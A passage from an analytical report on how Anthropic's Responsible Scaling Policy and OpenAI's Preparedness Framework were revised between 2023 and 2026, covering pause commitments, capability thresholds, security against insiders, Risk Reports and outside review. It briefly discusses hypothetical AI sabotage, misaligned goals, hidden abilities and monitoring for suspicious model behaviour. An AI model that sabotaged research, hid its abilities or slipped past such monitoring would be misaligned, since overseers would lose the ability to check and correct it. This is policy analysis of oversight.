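Revising a policy also does not guarantee that outsiders will think better of the company. xAI was one of the four companies with a recorded update by late 2025, but it fell from fourth place to seventh in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). Meta, which had no recorded update by then, rose from sixth to fourth. The index grades much more than scaling policies, so these changes in rank cannot be attributed to the revisions or the lack of them.

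## What Anthropic's revisions changed

Over eight revisions, Anthropic loosened the rules for when it must stop building or releasing a model, but expanded what it must report and who may check it. The largest change came in February 2026, when version 3.0 withdrew the promise to pause regardless of what other companies did. Some smaller revisions also matter because they moved the capability thresholds that trigger the strictest remaining duties.

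### The starting point in 2023

In version 1.0, Anthropic promised to pause training or delay releases whenever its models became too capable for its safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement from the same period, called this promise "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the policy. The company also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

Version 1.0 also had a numerical safety margin. Anthropic would test a model after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and would design the tests to trigger at about one-sixth of the effective compute at which a dangerous ability would appear. If that ability would appear at 600 units, for example, the tests would trigger at 100. A model that passed at 99 units would be tested again by 396, and would trigger the test while still well short of 600.

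The policy had one explicit escape clause, which let Anthropic loosen its restrictions substantially if, say, a rogue state was scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Anthropic would first have to consult governments and make its case in public as far as possible. Ordinary competition was not a valid reason. A footnote explained that a catastrophic risk from other companies' language models would not make the same risk from Anthropic's acceptable.

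### Version 2.0: fewer fixed numbers, more written argument

The October 2024 revision replaced many specific rules with general standards. The table gives the main changes and the reasons in Anthropic's changelog.

| Change | Direction | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Full tests after six months of improvements, not three | Looser | The short cycle favoured frequent tests over thorough ones |
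| No fixed sixfold buffer; informal forecasts instead | Looser | The science of evaluation cannot yet support a precise figure |
| No tests fixed in advance; staff must argue that a model is far enough below each threshold | Mixed | The best tests change too often for the board to approve each one |
| Early signs of self-replication no longer trigger ASL-3, only more testing and faster preparation | Looser | Ability at that level would not need ASL-3 |
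| New AI research threshold | Tighter | Such models could outpace the company's ability to assess them |
| ASL-3 safeguards described by their result, not by a list of measures | Mixed | The company can adapt them as it learns |
| ASL-2 security need not stop distillation (training a copy on a model's answers) | Looser | Models at this level are not yet dangerous enough |
| Capability Reports, Safeguards Reports and outside expert input | Tighter | Decision makers get a fuller picture |

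The change to testing is hard to classify because it gave Anthropic more discretion but also put the burden of proof on the company. Version 1.0 required stricter safeguards if a model passed a test that Anthropic had chosen beforehand. Version 2.0 required them unless Anthropic could show that the model was safely below the threshold, and the company's own officers judged that argument. Opus 4 had ASL-3 safeguards at its release because of this burden of proof.

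The standard for releasing an ASL-3 model became easier to meet. Under version 1.0, a model could be released only if world-class experts attacked its safeguards, probably for dozens of hours on each subject, and failed to get information that would significantly enable a catastrophe. Version 2.0 set no minimum number of hours and required tests showing that realistic attackers were highly unlikely to "consistently" get information that "greatly" increased their ability to do harm. A safeguard that attackers occasionally beat could therefore meet the later standard but not the earlier one.

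Along with the new text, Anthropic published a review of its first year under the policy and admitted four shortfalls:

- It had finished its latest tests three days after the three-month deadline.
- It had replaced the placeholder tasks for testing autonomy without revising the policy, which an ambiguous clause may have required it to do.
- Some tests lacked basic ways of drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts.
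- In one subject area, it had not designed its tests to establish the sixfold buffer, and had relied on rough predictions.

Anthropic judged that all four shortfalls posed minimal risk. The three-day delay is trivial, but the weak testing is more worrying, because a test that fails to draw out a dangerous ability makes the model look safe. For the deadline, the autonomy tasks and the buffer, Anthropic changed or clarified the rule so that its practice would comply. For the weak testing, it mainly changed its practice, by starting to track the gaps systematically. This fits Anthropic's own conclusion that it needed more flexible policies and better tracking of compliance.

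One loosening does not appear in the changelog. Version 1.0 ruled out using rivals' models as an excuse, but version 2.2 contains the exception for careless rivals. Version 2.2 amended only a different footnote, so the exception must have been added in version 2.0 or 2.1. The promise to plan the company's finances around a possible pause is also missing from version 2.2, which instead calls for exercises and for setting expectations with "internal stakeholders".

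### Versions 2.1 and 2.2: new thresholds and fewer insiders

In March 2025, version 2.1 split the AI research threshold in two. Version 2.0 had a single threshold for a model that could either do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic or dramatically speed up the growth of AI capabilities. The first ability became a threshold called AI R&D-4, and the second became a higher threshold called AI R&D-5.

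The split tightened the rules for the more dangerous models. Version 2.0 required at least ASL-3 security for both abilities, though Anthropic expected to need more. Version 2.1 raised the minimum for AI R&D-5 to ASL-4 security, which is meant to stop theft by states. For AI R&D-4, it kept the ASL-3 minimum, dropped the expectation of stronger security, and required a written case that Anthropic had dealt with the risk of a model pursuing its own goals.

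Anthropic defined the AI R&D-5 threshold numerically in an appendix to version 2.2. It estimated that from 2018 to early 2024, computing power for training grew 4.2-fold a year, while better algorithms contributed another 2.8-fold and improvements after training another threefold. Multiplied together, these give about 35-fold growth a year. A model would cross the threshold if growth sped up enough for two years of progress at that rate to happen in one, a roughly thousandfold increase.

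Version 2.1 also added a second weapons threshold, CBRN-4, for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state programme. This tightened the policy on paper, but Anthropic had not yet written the ASL-4 standards it expected CBRN-4 to require. In the same revision, it dropped its promise to define each level's evaluations in advance.

Version 2.2 clearly loosened the ASL-3 security standard. The standard previously required Anthropic to guard against most dishonest employees, and excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new footnote excludes all "sophisticated" insiders, and Anthropic counts employees as sophisticated if they have access to the systems that process model weights, or can request temporary access, regardless of skill. The standard therefore no longer covers the employees best placed to steal the weights, such as an engineer who maintains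 those systems, even if no government has recruited them. It still covers employees without access, such as an accountant.

Anthropic's reason was that the main biological danger comes from many people using an unguarded model, which is more likely to result from a widely shared jailbreak than from theft. It added that few employees could steal a model, and that the danger at AI R&D-4 was sabotage by the model itself. The argument about likelihood is coherent, but it gives little weight to how bad a theft would be. Anthropic can't recall a stolen model the way it can patch a jailbreak. In version 1.0, Anthropic's main reason for ASL-3 security was that a stolen model could be used as a weapon. The amendment also took effect the month Anthropic first had to meet the standard.

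### Version 3.0: the end of the unconditional pause

GovAI traces the commitment to pause through all four versions before 3.0. In version 2.2, the detailed steps for a model without adequate safeguards applied only to models that needed ASL-3. For more dangerous models, Anthropic made a general promise not to train or deploy them without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. It also promised to describe the safeguards for each threshold before training or deploying a model that reached it. There was no ASL-4 standard, so under these promises Anthropic would have had to write one, and then meet it, before going past CBRN-4 or AI R&D-5.

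Version 3.0 removed that obstacle by replacing the ceiling on risk with an aim to ensure that "the benefits of our models exceed their costs". Anthropic can now go ahead with a high-risk model if the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer judge that the benefits justify the risk, but it must explain that judgment publicly. The only remaining duties to delay are in Appendix A, and they depend on what competitors do.

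Anthropic moved many of the old safeguards into a list of recommendations for the whole industry, alongside a shorter list of things it plans to do itself.

| Ability | Required by version 2.2 | Anthropic's own plan in version 3.0 | Recommended for the industry in version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helping novices make known weapons | ASL-3 deployment and security standards | Keep or improve ASL-3 protections | A strong argument that individuals and small teams are not significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
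| Helping expert teams make new weapons | ASL-4 standards expected, but not yet written | ASL-3 protections for more kinds of use; advice to policymakers on detection and response | The same argument for well-resourced attackers, probably with security against states |
| Sabotage by a trusted model | A written case on misaligned goals once a model reaches AI R&D-4 | Describe abilities, monitoring and risk in Risk Reports | A strong argument that the model will not make a later catastrophe much likelier |
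| Automating AI research | At AI R&D-5, at least ASL-4 security | Security research, logs of all critical development, alignment tests and outside review of Risk Reports | Protection against states and against the company's own staff, including its chief executive |

Anthropic still firmly commits to the first row, which requires protections at least as strong as ASL-3. The gap between the company's plan and its recommendation is widest in the last row, where it recommends security roughly at SL4, the second-highest of five levels defined by the research institute RAND, but commits only to research projects that might lead to it. Anthropic expects to "lead the industry" in reducing risk but does not guarantee how safe its models will be.

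Version 3.0 also narrowed what the thresholds cover. It dropped AI R&D-4, leaving only the higher AI research threshold. Its weapons thresholds still cover chemical and biological weapons, but no longer radiological and nuclear ones. Version 2.2 listed cyber operations among the abilities Anthropic would keep assessing with experts, but version 3.0's table has no entry for them. Anthropic did not explain any of these three changes in its announcement. The new sabotage threshold partly replaces AI R&D-4 and is stricter in one respect, because it applies as soon as serious sabotage is plausible, even if the model can't do a researcher's whole job.

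### The Roadmap, Risk Reports and outside review

Anthropic wanted the new version to keep the internal pressure that hard deadlines had created. Its main tool for this is the Frontier Safety Roadmap, which lists public goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. The company grades its own progress. The first goals included outperforming the hundreds of people in its bug bounty programme at finding weaknesses in its safeguards, and using AI to search records of its development work for suspicious behaviour by staff or models. Missing a goal has no fixed consequence, and the company describes the goals as "nonbinding but publicly-declared".

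How much pressure this creates depends on the goals. By April 2, 2026, five weeks after publication, Anthropic had achieved two of them by launching its "moonshot" security projects and completing an internal report on how changes to data retention could improve its safeguards. Neither goal required it to reach a particular level of protection. Anthropic then replaced the launch goal with more detailed goals for the projects, which should be a better test.

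Risk Reports are the more substantial addition. Every three to six months, Anthropic must publish an assessment of all its public models and some that it uses only internally. For each danger, it must describe the evidence about what the models can do, the safeguards in place and the remaining risk. It must also state whether it believes a model has crossed a threshold, and whether its safeguards meet the recommendation for the industry. In later reports, it must disclose where its practice departed from what it had described before and review its past decisions to use powerful models internally.

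This tightens the policy. Under version 2.2, Anthropic published summaries when it released a model, and expected to share results with the US government instead if it kept the model private. A Risk Report also covers the company's models together, so outsiders can see dangers that come from how Anthropic uses a model as well as from what the model can do. But Anthropic may still go ahead even if it reports that its safeguards fall short of its own recommendation.

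Anthropic must commission an outside review only if a Risk Report covers a model past the AI research threshold and the public version is significantly redacted. At least one independent organisation then gets the report with only legally necessary redactions. Anthropic asks the reviewers to comment publicly within 30 days, and they may criticise its conduct as well as its reasoning. Neither the reviewers nor their superiors may have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal ties to anyone there. In February 2026, Anthropic said that none of its models yet required such a review, though it was running pilots.

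### The argument over version 3.0

Anthropic defended the rewrite by reviewing the four aims it had for the policy in 2023. It concluded that two had largely succeeded and two had not.

The policy was meant to require safety work before a model could be launched, and Anthropic believes that it did. The ASL-3 standard pushed the company to build better filters against biological and chemical misuse, at a reasonable cost. The policy was also meant to start a "race to the top", and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months. The evidence that Anthropic's policy led them to do so is weaker, because METR was promoting the same idea to several companies at the time.

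Anthropic also hoped the policy would build agreement about danger, since a model that crossed a threshold would be evidence to show governments and other companies. But its models came close to thresholds without clearly passing them, which made the public case weak. Finally, Anthropic had hoped that governments would be helping by the time it reached the higher levels, but it found that they had moved slowly and that policy had turned towards competitiveness and growth.

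Together, these two failures meant that the old rules could force a company to stop, perhaps for years, without evidence that would persuade anyone else to stop too. A company that must treat a model as dangerous whenever it cannot prove otherwise will reach the higher levels while the evidence is still ambiguous, and must then stop if it can't meet the safeguards for those levels on its own. The prospect of halting the company's main work also puts pressure on the staff who decide whether a model has crossed the threshold. Anthropic considered writing ASL-4 and ASL-5 standards that would be easy to meet, but rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy. Openly weakening its commitments at least let outsiders see what had changed.

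The main objection is that Anthropic withdrew its central promise just as keeping it was about to become a burden, and gave that burden and the lack of support from others as its reasons. Anthropic acknowledges that it recognised from the start that the later safeguards would probably be hard or impossible for one company to achieve. The main difference by 2026 was that governments had not stepped in since 2023. An unconditional promise should have covered that case, and version 1.0 allowed an exception only in an extreme emergency.

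The timing partly supports this objection. On February 10, 2026, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic reported that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had reached AI R&D-4, although it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not. But crossing that threshold would probably not have forced a pause, because it required only ASL-3 security, which Anthropic already had, and a written case about misaligned goals, much of which it could have taken from the sabotage report it published the same day. The promise would have become a serious burden only at the next thresholds, AI R&D-5 and CBRN-4.

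It is also unclear whether the old requirements were impossible to meet. Anthropic gave the example of SL5, RAND's highest security level, which RAND judged "currently not possible". But Anthropic itself recommends roughly SL4 for the most dangerous models. The example shows that a company could not have met SL5 alone, but not whether a long delay would have been enough to reach SL4.

The change has a further drawback if other companies copy it. Anthropic counts its rivals' imitation of the first version as a success. If they imitated it because Anthropic had shown that a company could have a strict policy and stay competitive, Anthropic's conclusion that the strictest part was unworkable gives them a reason to weaken their own policies. But rivals could also copy the Risk Reports, which would be easier to adopt than a promise to stop.

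### Versions 3.1 to 3.4: redefining the thresholds

Anthropic published four more revisions between April and July 2026.

| Version | Change | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | New definition of the AI research threshold | Mixed |
| 3.1 | States that Anthropic may pause in cases not covered by Appendix A | Clarifying |
| 3.2 | The Long-Term Benefit Trust can demand outside reviews, must approve reviewers and gets regular briefings | Tighter |
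| 3.3 | New definition of the threshold for novel weapons | Mixed |
| 3.3 | Fewer cases in which a new model needs its own risk analysis between Risk Reports | Slightly looser |
| 3.4 | AI research threshold also requires progress at twice the fastest past rate | Looser |
| 3.4 | Full Risk Reports go to at least 200 employees, not to all staff with regular clearance | Looser |
| 3.4 | Risk Reports may describe the situation up to 30 days before publication | Looser |
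| 3.4 | Anthropic must disclose that it has made each redaction | Tighter |
| 3.4 | Several outside reviewers may divide a report between them | Clarifying |

Anthropic said that some information in the reports was too sensitive to share across a growing company, and that an earlier cut-off date would allow more thorough work. Both reasons are plausible, but fewer employees now see the full reports, and Anthropic had relied on those who did to object if the public version left out too much.

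Anthropic's revisions made the novel weapons threshold easier to reach in one way and harder in another. In version 3.1, a model crossed it by significantly helping a team, such as one with moderate resources and expert support, to make a weapon far more destructive than COVID-19. In the current wording, which Anthropic's changelog dates to version 3.3, the weapon need only be capable of harm comparable to COVID-19. But the model must now be able to replace the rare expertise that is the main barrier to making such a weapon. A team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes would have to be able to use the model throughout the process, from design to release, in place of one of a few hundred world-leading specialists.

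A model that sped up such a team's work considerably but left one difficult step to a specialist could have crossed the old threshold and would not cross the new one. Most of the uncertainty about a model is likely to concern how much it helps, so the threshold has probably become harder to reach in practice. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* reports that the system card for Claude Opus 4.8 describes the change as a clarification, not a substantive revision. That description understates the change, because the new text alters both the help a model must give and the harm that counts.

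Version 3.0 set the AI research threshold at the point where a model could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling researchers' productivity or doubling the overall rate of progress, and in version 3.1 Anthropic chose the second meaning. That threshold is harder to reach. Progress also depends on computing power, so doubling researchers' productivity does not necessarily double the rate of progress.

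Version 3.1 also added another way to cross the threshold. A model now crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, regardless of the rate of progress. Otherwise, progress must be twice as fast as it would have been without significant help from AI, and automated research must plausibly account for much of the difference. Version 3.1 thus ruled out the more lenient reading of the progress requirement.

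Version 3.4 made the second route harder. Progress must now also be twice as fast as the best sustained rate Anthropic observed before AI contributed much to the research, measured over at least three generations of models. Suppose the best earlier rate was 10 points a year on some index of AI ability. Other sources of progress then weaken, so the rate would be 5 without AI tools but stays at 10 with them. This would count as a doubling under version 3.1, because 10 is twice 5, but under version 3.4 the rate would have to reach 20.

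Anthropic argues that steady progress of this kind gives little reason to expect the runaway acceleration it wants the threshold to detect. Version 3.4 therefore also requires that the trend "seems likely to" lead to still faster progress, whereas version 3.1 required only that it "could". This reasoning fits that aim but leaves out a different danger. In the example, AI systems would already be responsible for half of all progress, and people might struggle to check their work even if the overall pace looked normal. Anthropic suggested adding earlier thresholds with lighter duties in version 3.0, and repeated the suggestion in version 3.4 without adding any.

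A higher AI research threshold also postpones other duties, because crossing it is one of the conditions for mandatory outside review and for the two clauses in Appendix A that can require a delay. The Trust can demand a review sooner, but not a delay.

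## Anthropic's releases beside the dates of its revisions

At least four of Anthropic's eight revisions took effect in the two weeks before it released a model, compared with about two expected by chance. Only one of the four, the security amendment of May 2025, clearly made a release easier to justify. Since February 2026 the policy has contained few rules that could hold a model back. Anthropic's two largest acts of restraint that year, the limited release of Claude Mythos Preview and a training delay announced in November, went beyond what the policy required.

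### How many revisions would precede a release by chance

A company that launches models often will publish many of its revisions shortly before a launch, whatever its motives, so the timing alone doesn't show that it changed a rule to fit the model. If it releases eight models a year, evenly spaced, the 14 days before each release add up to 112 of the year's 365 days, and about 31 percent of revisions published on random days would fall in those periods.

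Anthropic's actual releases give similar figures. The table counts every date on which the company released a new or upgraded Claude model, including small ones.

| Year | Release dates | Days that fall in the 14 days before a release | Revisions | Revisions followed by a release within 14 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 5 | 70 of 366 (19%) | 1 | 1 (version 2.0) |
| 2025 | 6 | 84 of 365 (23%) | 2 | 1 (version 2.2) |
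| 2026, to November 9 | at least 7 | 98 of 313 (31%) | 5 | at least 2 (versions 3.1 and 3.3) |

The 2025 releases were Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Opus 4, Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The count for 2026 includes Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6, Mythos Preview, Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Mythos 5.2. Some of the 14-day periods overlap, so the true percentages are slightly lower.

At these rates, about 2.2 of the eight revisions would precede a release by chance, and four or more would do so about 15 percent of the time. The suspicion looks somewhat stronger if only the ten or so largest releases count. Version 2.0 is then no longer a match, because only an upgrade of Claude 3.5 Sonnet followed it. About one match would be expected by chance, and three or more would occur about 8 percent of the time. Eight revisions are too few for either result to be conclusive. Better evidence comes from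 looking at what each revision changed and whether the model's release required the change.

### Claude Opus 4 and the narrower security standard

Version 2.2 had been in force for eight days when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on May 22, 2025. Anthropic could not show that the model was far enough below the threshold for helping novices make biological and similar weapons, so the policy required ASL-3 safeguards, which the company had in place.

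Anthropic had been preparing these safeguards for months. In October 2024 it described plans for four layers of defence: access rules for different kinds of customer, classifiers that check prompts and answers in real time, slower monitoring of past conversations, and a rapid response to new jailbreaks. For security, it planned to require several people to authorise any access to model weights, set up an insider-threat programme, and plant fake weights as a trap for thieves. These plans were non-binding, but Anthropic wrote them to meet a standard in its policy, and most of the work had no obvious commercial purpose. The policy therefore changed what the company built before the release.

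Version 2.2 removed the requirement to guard against ordinary engineers with access to the systems that process the model weights. Anthropic has not said whether its protections would have met the earlier standard, so outsiders cannot tell whether it could have released Opus 4 on the same day without the amendment.

Anthropic's October plans suggest that it was working on insider threats anyway, and its argument that a jailbreak was a more likely danger than theft may be correct. But it could have applied the old standard to Opus 4, which was already in testing, and the new one to its successor. Instead, it changed the standard just before it first had to meet it. Anthropic followed the policy in force on May 22, but of the four releases considered here, the release of Opus 4 supports the suspicion most.

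### Claude Opus 4.6 and the threshold that was hard to rule out

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in early February 2026, version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy was almost nine months old. The threshold at issue for this release was AI R&D-4, the ability to do an entry-level researcher's whole job. If the model had crossed it, the policy would have required only one more thing of Anthropic, a written case addressing the risks of the model pursuing misaligned goals.

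Anthropic determined that Opus 4.6 did not cross the threshold, but acknowledged that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". On February 10 it published the sabotage report it had promised when it launched Opus 4.5.

Whether Anthropic followed the policy depends on how strictly one reads the burden of proof, since staff members' judgment is weak evidence that a model is below a threshold. The answer made little practical difference, because Anthropic complied in substance: the sabotage report covered much of what the written case would have contained. The threshold led Anthropic to produce a document it might not otherwise have written, but there is no sign that the threshold affected the release.

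Version 3.0 followed on February 24. Opus 4.6 was already available, so the new version could not have helped its release, and the 14-day test does not count it. It affected later models, which were no longer subject to either AI R&D-4 or the unconditional promise to pause. Anthropic was very probably drafting the rewrite while it assessed Opus 4.6. One of the first goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap is dated February 19, according to Anthropic's archive of past goals, and a complete rewrite of the policy would have taken longer than the nine days before that.

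Anthropic's leaders cited future competition as their reason and did not mention any particular model. One executive told *TIME* that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. A board member wrote that the new system avoided "tying [ourselves] to the mast". In the *Odyssey*, Odysseus has his crew tie him to the mast because he knows that he will want to steer towards the Sirens. A critic could reply that a scaling policy is meant to bind a company in just this way.

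### Claude Mythos Preview: restraint without a rule

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, five days after version 3.1 took effect. It did not release the model to the public, citing a leap in its hacking ability. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave selected organisations access to the model to find and repair weaknesses in their own software. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). Epoch AI found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but was less sure of the practical gain in finding them.

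The policy had no capability threshold for hacking. Anthropic had to maintain its protections against biological and chemical misuse and publish an analysis of the model's risks, but it could have sold Mythos Preview to everyone without breaking a rule on cyberattacks. Anthropic followed the policy but restricted the model's release for other reasons.

This reflects better on Anthropic's judgment than on its policy. By holding back a model when it did not have to, the company showed some willingness to give up revenue. But customers, rivals and governments had no published rule for how dangerous a model must be before Anthropic restricts it, or for what would have to change before a similar model could go on general sale.

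Version 3.1's statement that Anthropic remained free to pause did not make releasing a model easier. Its new definition of the AI research threshold could have mattered more. If Mythos Preview doubled researchers' productivity without doubling the overall pace of progress, the new definition meant that Anthropic did not have to declare the threshold crossed, or to commission an outside review if it then heavily redacted its Risk Report. Even so, Anthropic could have released the model without the revision.

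### Claude Fable 5 and the redefined weapons threshold

Nine weeks later, on June 9, Anthropic put a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, on general sale. The release came 14 days after version 3.3. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* described the model as "the first public model in the Mythos class". Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explained that its safeguards send some requests to a weaker model.

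Version 3.3 had redefined the threshold for help with novel biological and chemical weapons, probably making it harder to reach. The revision could have spared Anthropic at most some extra filtering and an awkward public statement, though it looks like a rule adjusted for an approaching launch. If Anthropic had kept the old definition and found that Fable 5 crossed it, the company's own plan was to extend its ASL-3 protections to more kinds of use and send policymakers advice on detecting such weapons. It would not have had to delay the release.

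The same revision reduced the number of cases in which a new model needs its own risk analysis between Risk Reports. Anthropic must now produce one when it publicly releases a model significantly more capable than every model covered by its published risk analyses. It must also produce one within 30 days of determining that a model it uses internally could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than those models. A published analysis of Mythos Preview could therefore also cover the public release of a similar model. This is a reasonable way to avoid duplicate paperwork, but it overlooks the different risks of giving a model to the general public rather than to a few chosen organisations.

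Anthropic gave a fuller assessment in its August Risk Report, which had to cover every model publicly available by mid-July, including Fable 5. It argued that its models were unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and said it expected little harm from the misbehaviour it knew about. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from automated research was low.

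There is no sign that Anthropic broke its policy by releasing Fable 5, or that the policy constrained the release beyond the biological protections the company already had. Since version 3.0, there is much less reason to suspect that Anthropic changes its rules to fit its releases, because crossing a threshold no longer stops a release by itself. Moving a threshold mainly changes what Anthropic must report and who may check it.

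### The threshold finding of November 2026

In autumn 2026, Anthropic decided that the AI research threshold, the most important one left in its policy, had been met. The decision appeared in documents for the company's stock market listing. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares those documents version by version.

| Date | Document | Anthropic's position |
|---|---|---|
| August | Risk Report | Leading indicators point to acceleration "by less than a factor of 2" |
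| October 26 | Prospectus | The company might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened |
| November 2 | First amendment | This had already happened in the past; the company "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| November 9 | System card for Claude Mythos 5.2 | This model has not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
| November 10 | Second amendment | The company has met the threshold, judging by expected future models and its overall rate of progress |

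The last two statements are compatible because the system card covers one model, which Anthropic did not think was close to replacing its research staff, while the filing covers the pace of progress across models. Version 3.4 counts a doubling of that pace that the company expects, as well as one it has observed.

Anthropic gives an example of what it means for progress to double. Suppose in a normal year the company uses three times as much computing power and its algorithms become three times as efficient, a ninefold gain. Two such years would bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9), so progress has doubled if the company achieves that in one year.

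Counting expected progress makes the threshold more useful as a warning. Benchmark scores come after the research that produced them, so a company that waited for them might learn of an acceleration months late. But outsiders cannot check a forecast as they can a test result. According to Zinner, the filing does not specify which future models it means, how much faster progress will become, or when.

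Version 3.4, which made the AI research threshold harder to meet, took effect on July 8. The August Risk Report, in which Anthropic had to say whether it had crossed that threshold, covered its models as of July 15, only a week later. The 14-day test does not capture this timing. The change may not have affected the answer, because less than a twofold acceleration would probably have fallen short under the previous definition too. But the margin was narrow, and METR thinks it plausible that the July models had already crossed even the redefined threshold.

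The finding had limited consequences under version 3.4. Anthropic had already carried out part of its own plan for this threshold, which covers Risk Reports, security research, record-keeping, alignment tests and internal attacks on its safeguards. By October 6 it had finished the work on internal attacks, after comparing its automated system for finding jailbreaks with the results of bug bounties it ran on its biological filters between April and September.

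The stronger duties apply to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the AI research threshold. The pace of progress over several models can also meet the threshold, but the policy does not explain which of those models then counts as highly capable. If Mythos 5.2 does not count, Anthropic may have met the threshold without having any model that triggers a compulsory outside review.

The finding also did not require a delay. Appendix A can require one if Anthropic has a clear lead, and its phrase "will imminently develop" could well cover the models Anthropic was expecting. But Anthropic could hardly claim a clear lead, since its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that month that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Appendix A can also require a delay if every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards, but Anthropic has not said that they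 do.

On the public record, Anthropic followed its policy. It told investors about the finding sooner than the policy obliged it to tell the public, since its next Risk Report was not due until February 2027. On November 12 Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. Anthropic had said in the filing that it was still "evaluating the implications" and would publish more. Little of the policy's original if-then structure remained, since no rule obliged Anthropic to stop anything even after it declared its most serious threshold met.

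### The measures of November 30

Anthropic then slowed down anyway. In September, Amodei had argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must improve their models' abilities more slowly so that safety work could keep up. On November 30, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, he announced what the company itself would do.

News reports differed on what the company had delayed. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) described a delay in training, while Eadicicco reported a pause in the general release of new advanced models. These are separate measures, and Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, found both in the essay. The six-week delay applies to training. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, quotes the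 passage in which Amodei moved the start of pretraining, the first stage of building a model, from November to January. The changes did not affect models already on sale.

Amodei said the purpose of the training delay was to improve "the security guarding its model weights and the quality of its alignment". He said no incident had prompted the delay and that the company would extend it if safety work had not progressed enough by January. Rojas also reported that Anthropic was moving more than 100 technical staff from work on more capable models to safety projects.

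The essay also introduced a waiting period. After training a model that "advances the frontier", Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it in research meant to make future models more capable. The aim is to slow the cycle in which each model speeds up work on the next. Anthropic calls this an experiment, and Amodei proposed that the law should require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days at first.

The waiting period after each major model may matter more than the widely reported delay to one training run. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated that postponing one training run by six weeks would delay dangerous abilities by only two or three days, because other research would continue. He thought this figure was slightly too low. A 14-day wait after every major model would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. These estimates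 are medians from an uncertain forecasting model, but they suggest that the training delay did more to give Anthropic time for its own security work than to slow AI progress.

The delay would still be evidence that the policy is binding if the policy had caused it. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in so close a race. Investors did not treat it as a heavy loss. ABC News reported that the shares rose 15.9 percent that day, though other news may have moved them too. But Amodei's stated reasons were a higher standard of safety and the need for more time, and no clause of version 3.4 required any of these measures. The policy may have influenced the decision indirectly. At the AI research threshold, Anthropic recommends that the whole industry protect model weights against states and make a strong case that its models are safe, and the delay serves both aims.

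Amodei also wants governments to block the training or release of models past certain thresholds "without corresponding improvements in safety and security", which is close to the rule Anthropic removed from its own policy in February. This is consistent with Anthropic's view that such a rule works only if it binds every company. Until a government adopts one, the public has to rely on each company's judgment about when to slow down.

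Anthropic has not yet written the November measures into its policy. It updated its policy page on December 2, but version 3.4 remained the current text. On October 19, the company had announced that it was working on a framework for the pace of development, reasoning that rules about releasing dangerous models may need to be supplemented with rules about how fast research moves. It aims to publish the framework by January 15, 2027, and has promised to explain why if it decides not to, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). A proposal on government support for independent evaluators inside AI companies is due on December 15, 2026.

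The delayed pretraining run is also due to start in January. If Anthropic publishes the framework first and applies it to that run, outsiders will be able, for the first time since version 3.0, to compare a decision to train a frontier model with a written rule about when to wait.

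## OpenAI's revisions and its first model rated Critical

OpenAI still requires itself to halt development of the most dangerous models until it has specified safeguards for them, the kind of rule that Anthropic removed in February 2026. OpenAI kept this rule in its only revision of the Preparedness Framework, in April 2025, but chose to track fewer risks and promised less outside checking. The rule first mattered in August 2026, when OpenAI could not rule out that its coming model Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. The company paused part of the work, strengthened its protections and released the model 27 days later. OpenAI itself set the standard for those protections and judged that Astra met it.

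### What changed between 2023 and 2025

The table compares the Beta, the text OpenAI published in December 2023, with version 2. A "zero-day" is a software flaw unknown to the software's makers. A "misaligned" model is one that acts against its developers' intentions.

| Subject | Beta, December 2023 | Version 2, April 2025 | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levels | Low, Medium, High, Critical | High, Critical | Looser |
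| Tracked risks | Cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion; model autonomy | Biological and chemical weapons; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | Looser |
| Release | Only if the risk after safeguards is Medium or lower | A High model needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk | Mixed |
| Development at Critical | Only if safeguards bring the risk down to High or lower | Halt until OpenAI has specified Critical safeguards, then apply them during development | Mixed |
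| Testing the safeguards | Repeat the danger tests on the protected model | Test each safeguard and write a Safeguards Report | Tighter |
| Misaligned models | One sentence, for Critical models | Safeguards for High cyber models in large-scale internal use | Tighter |
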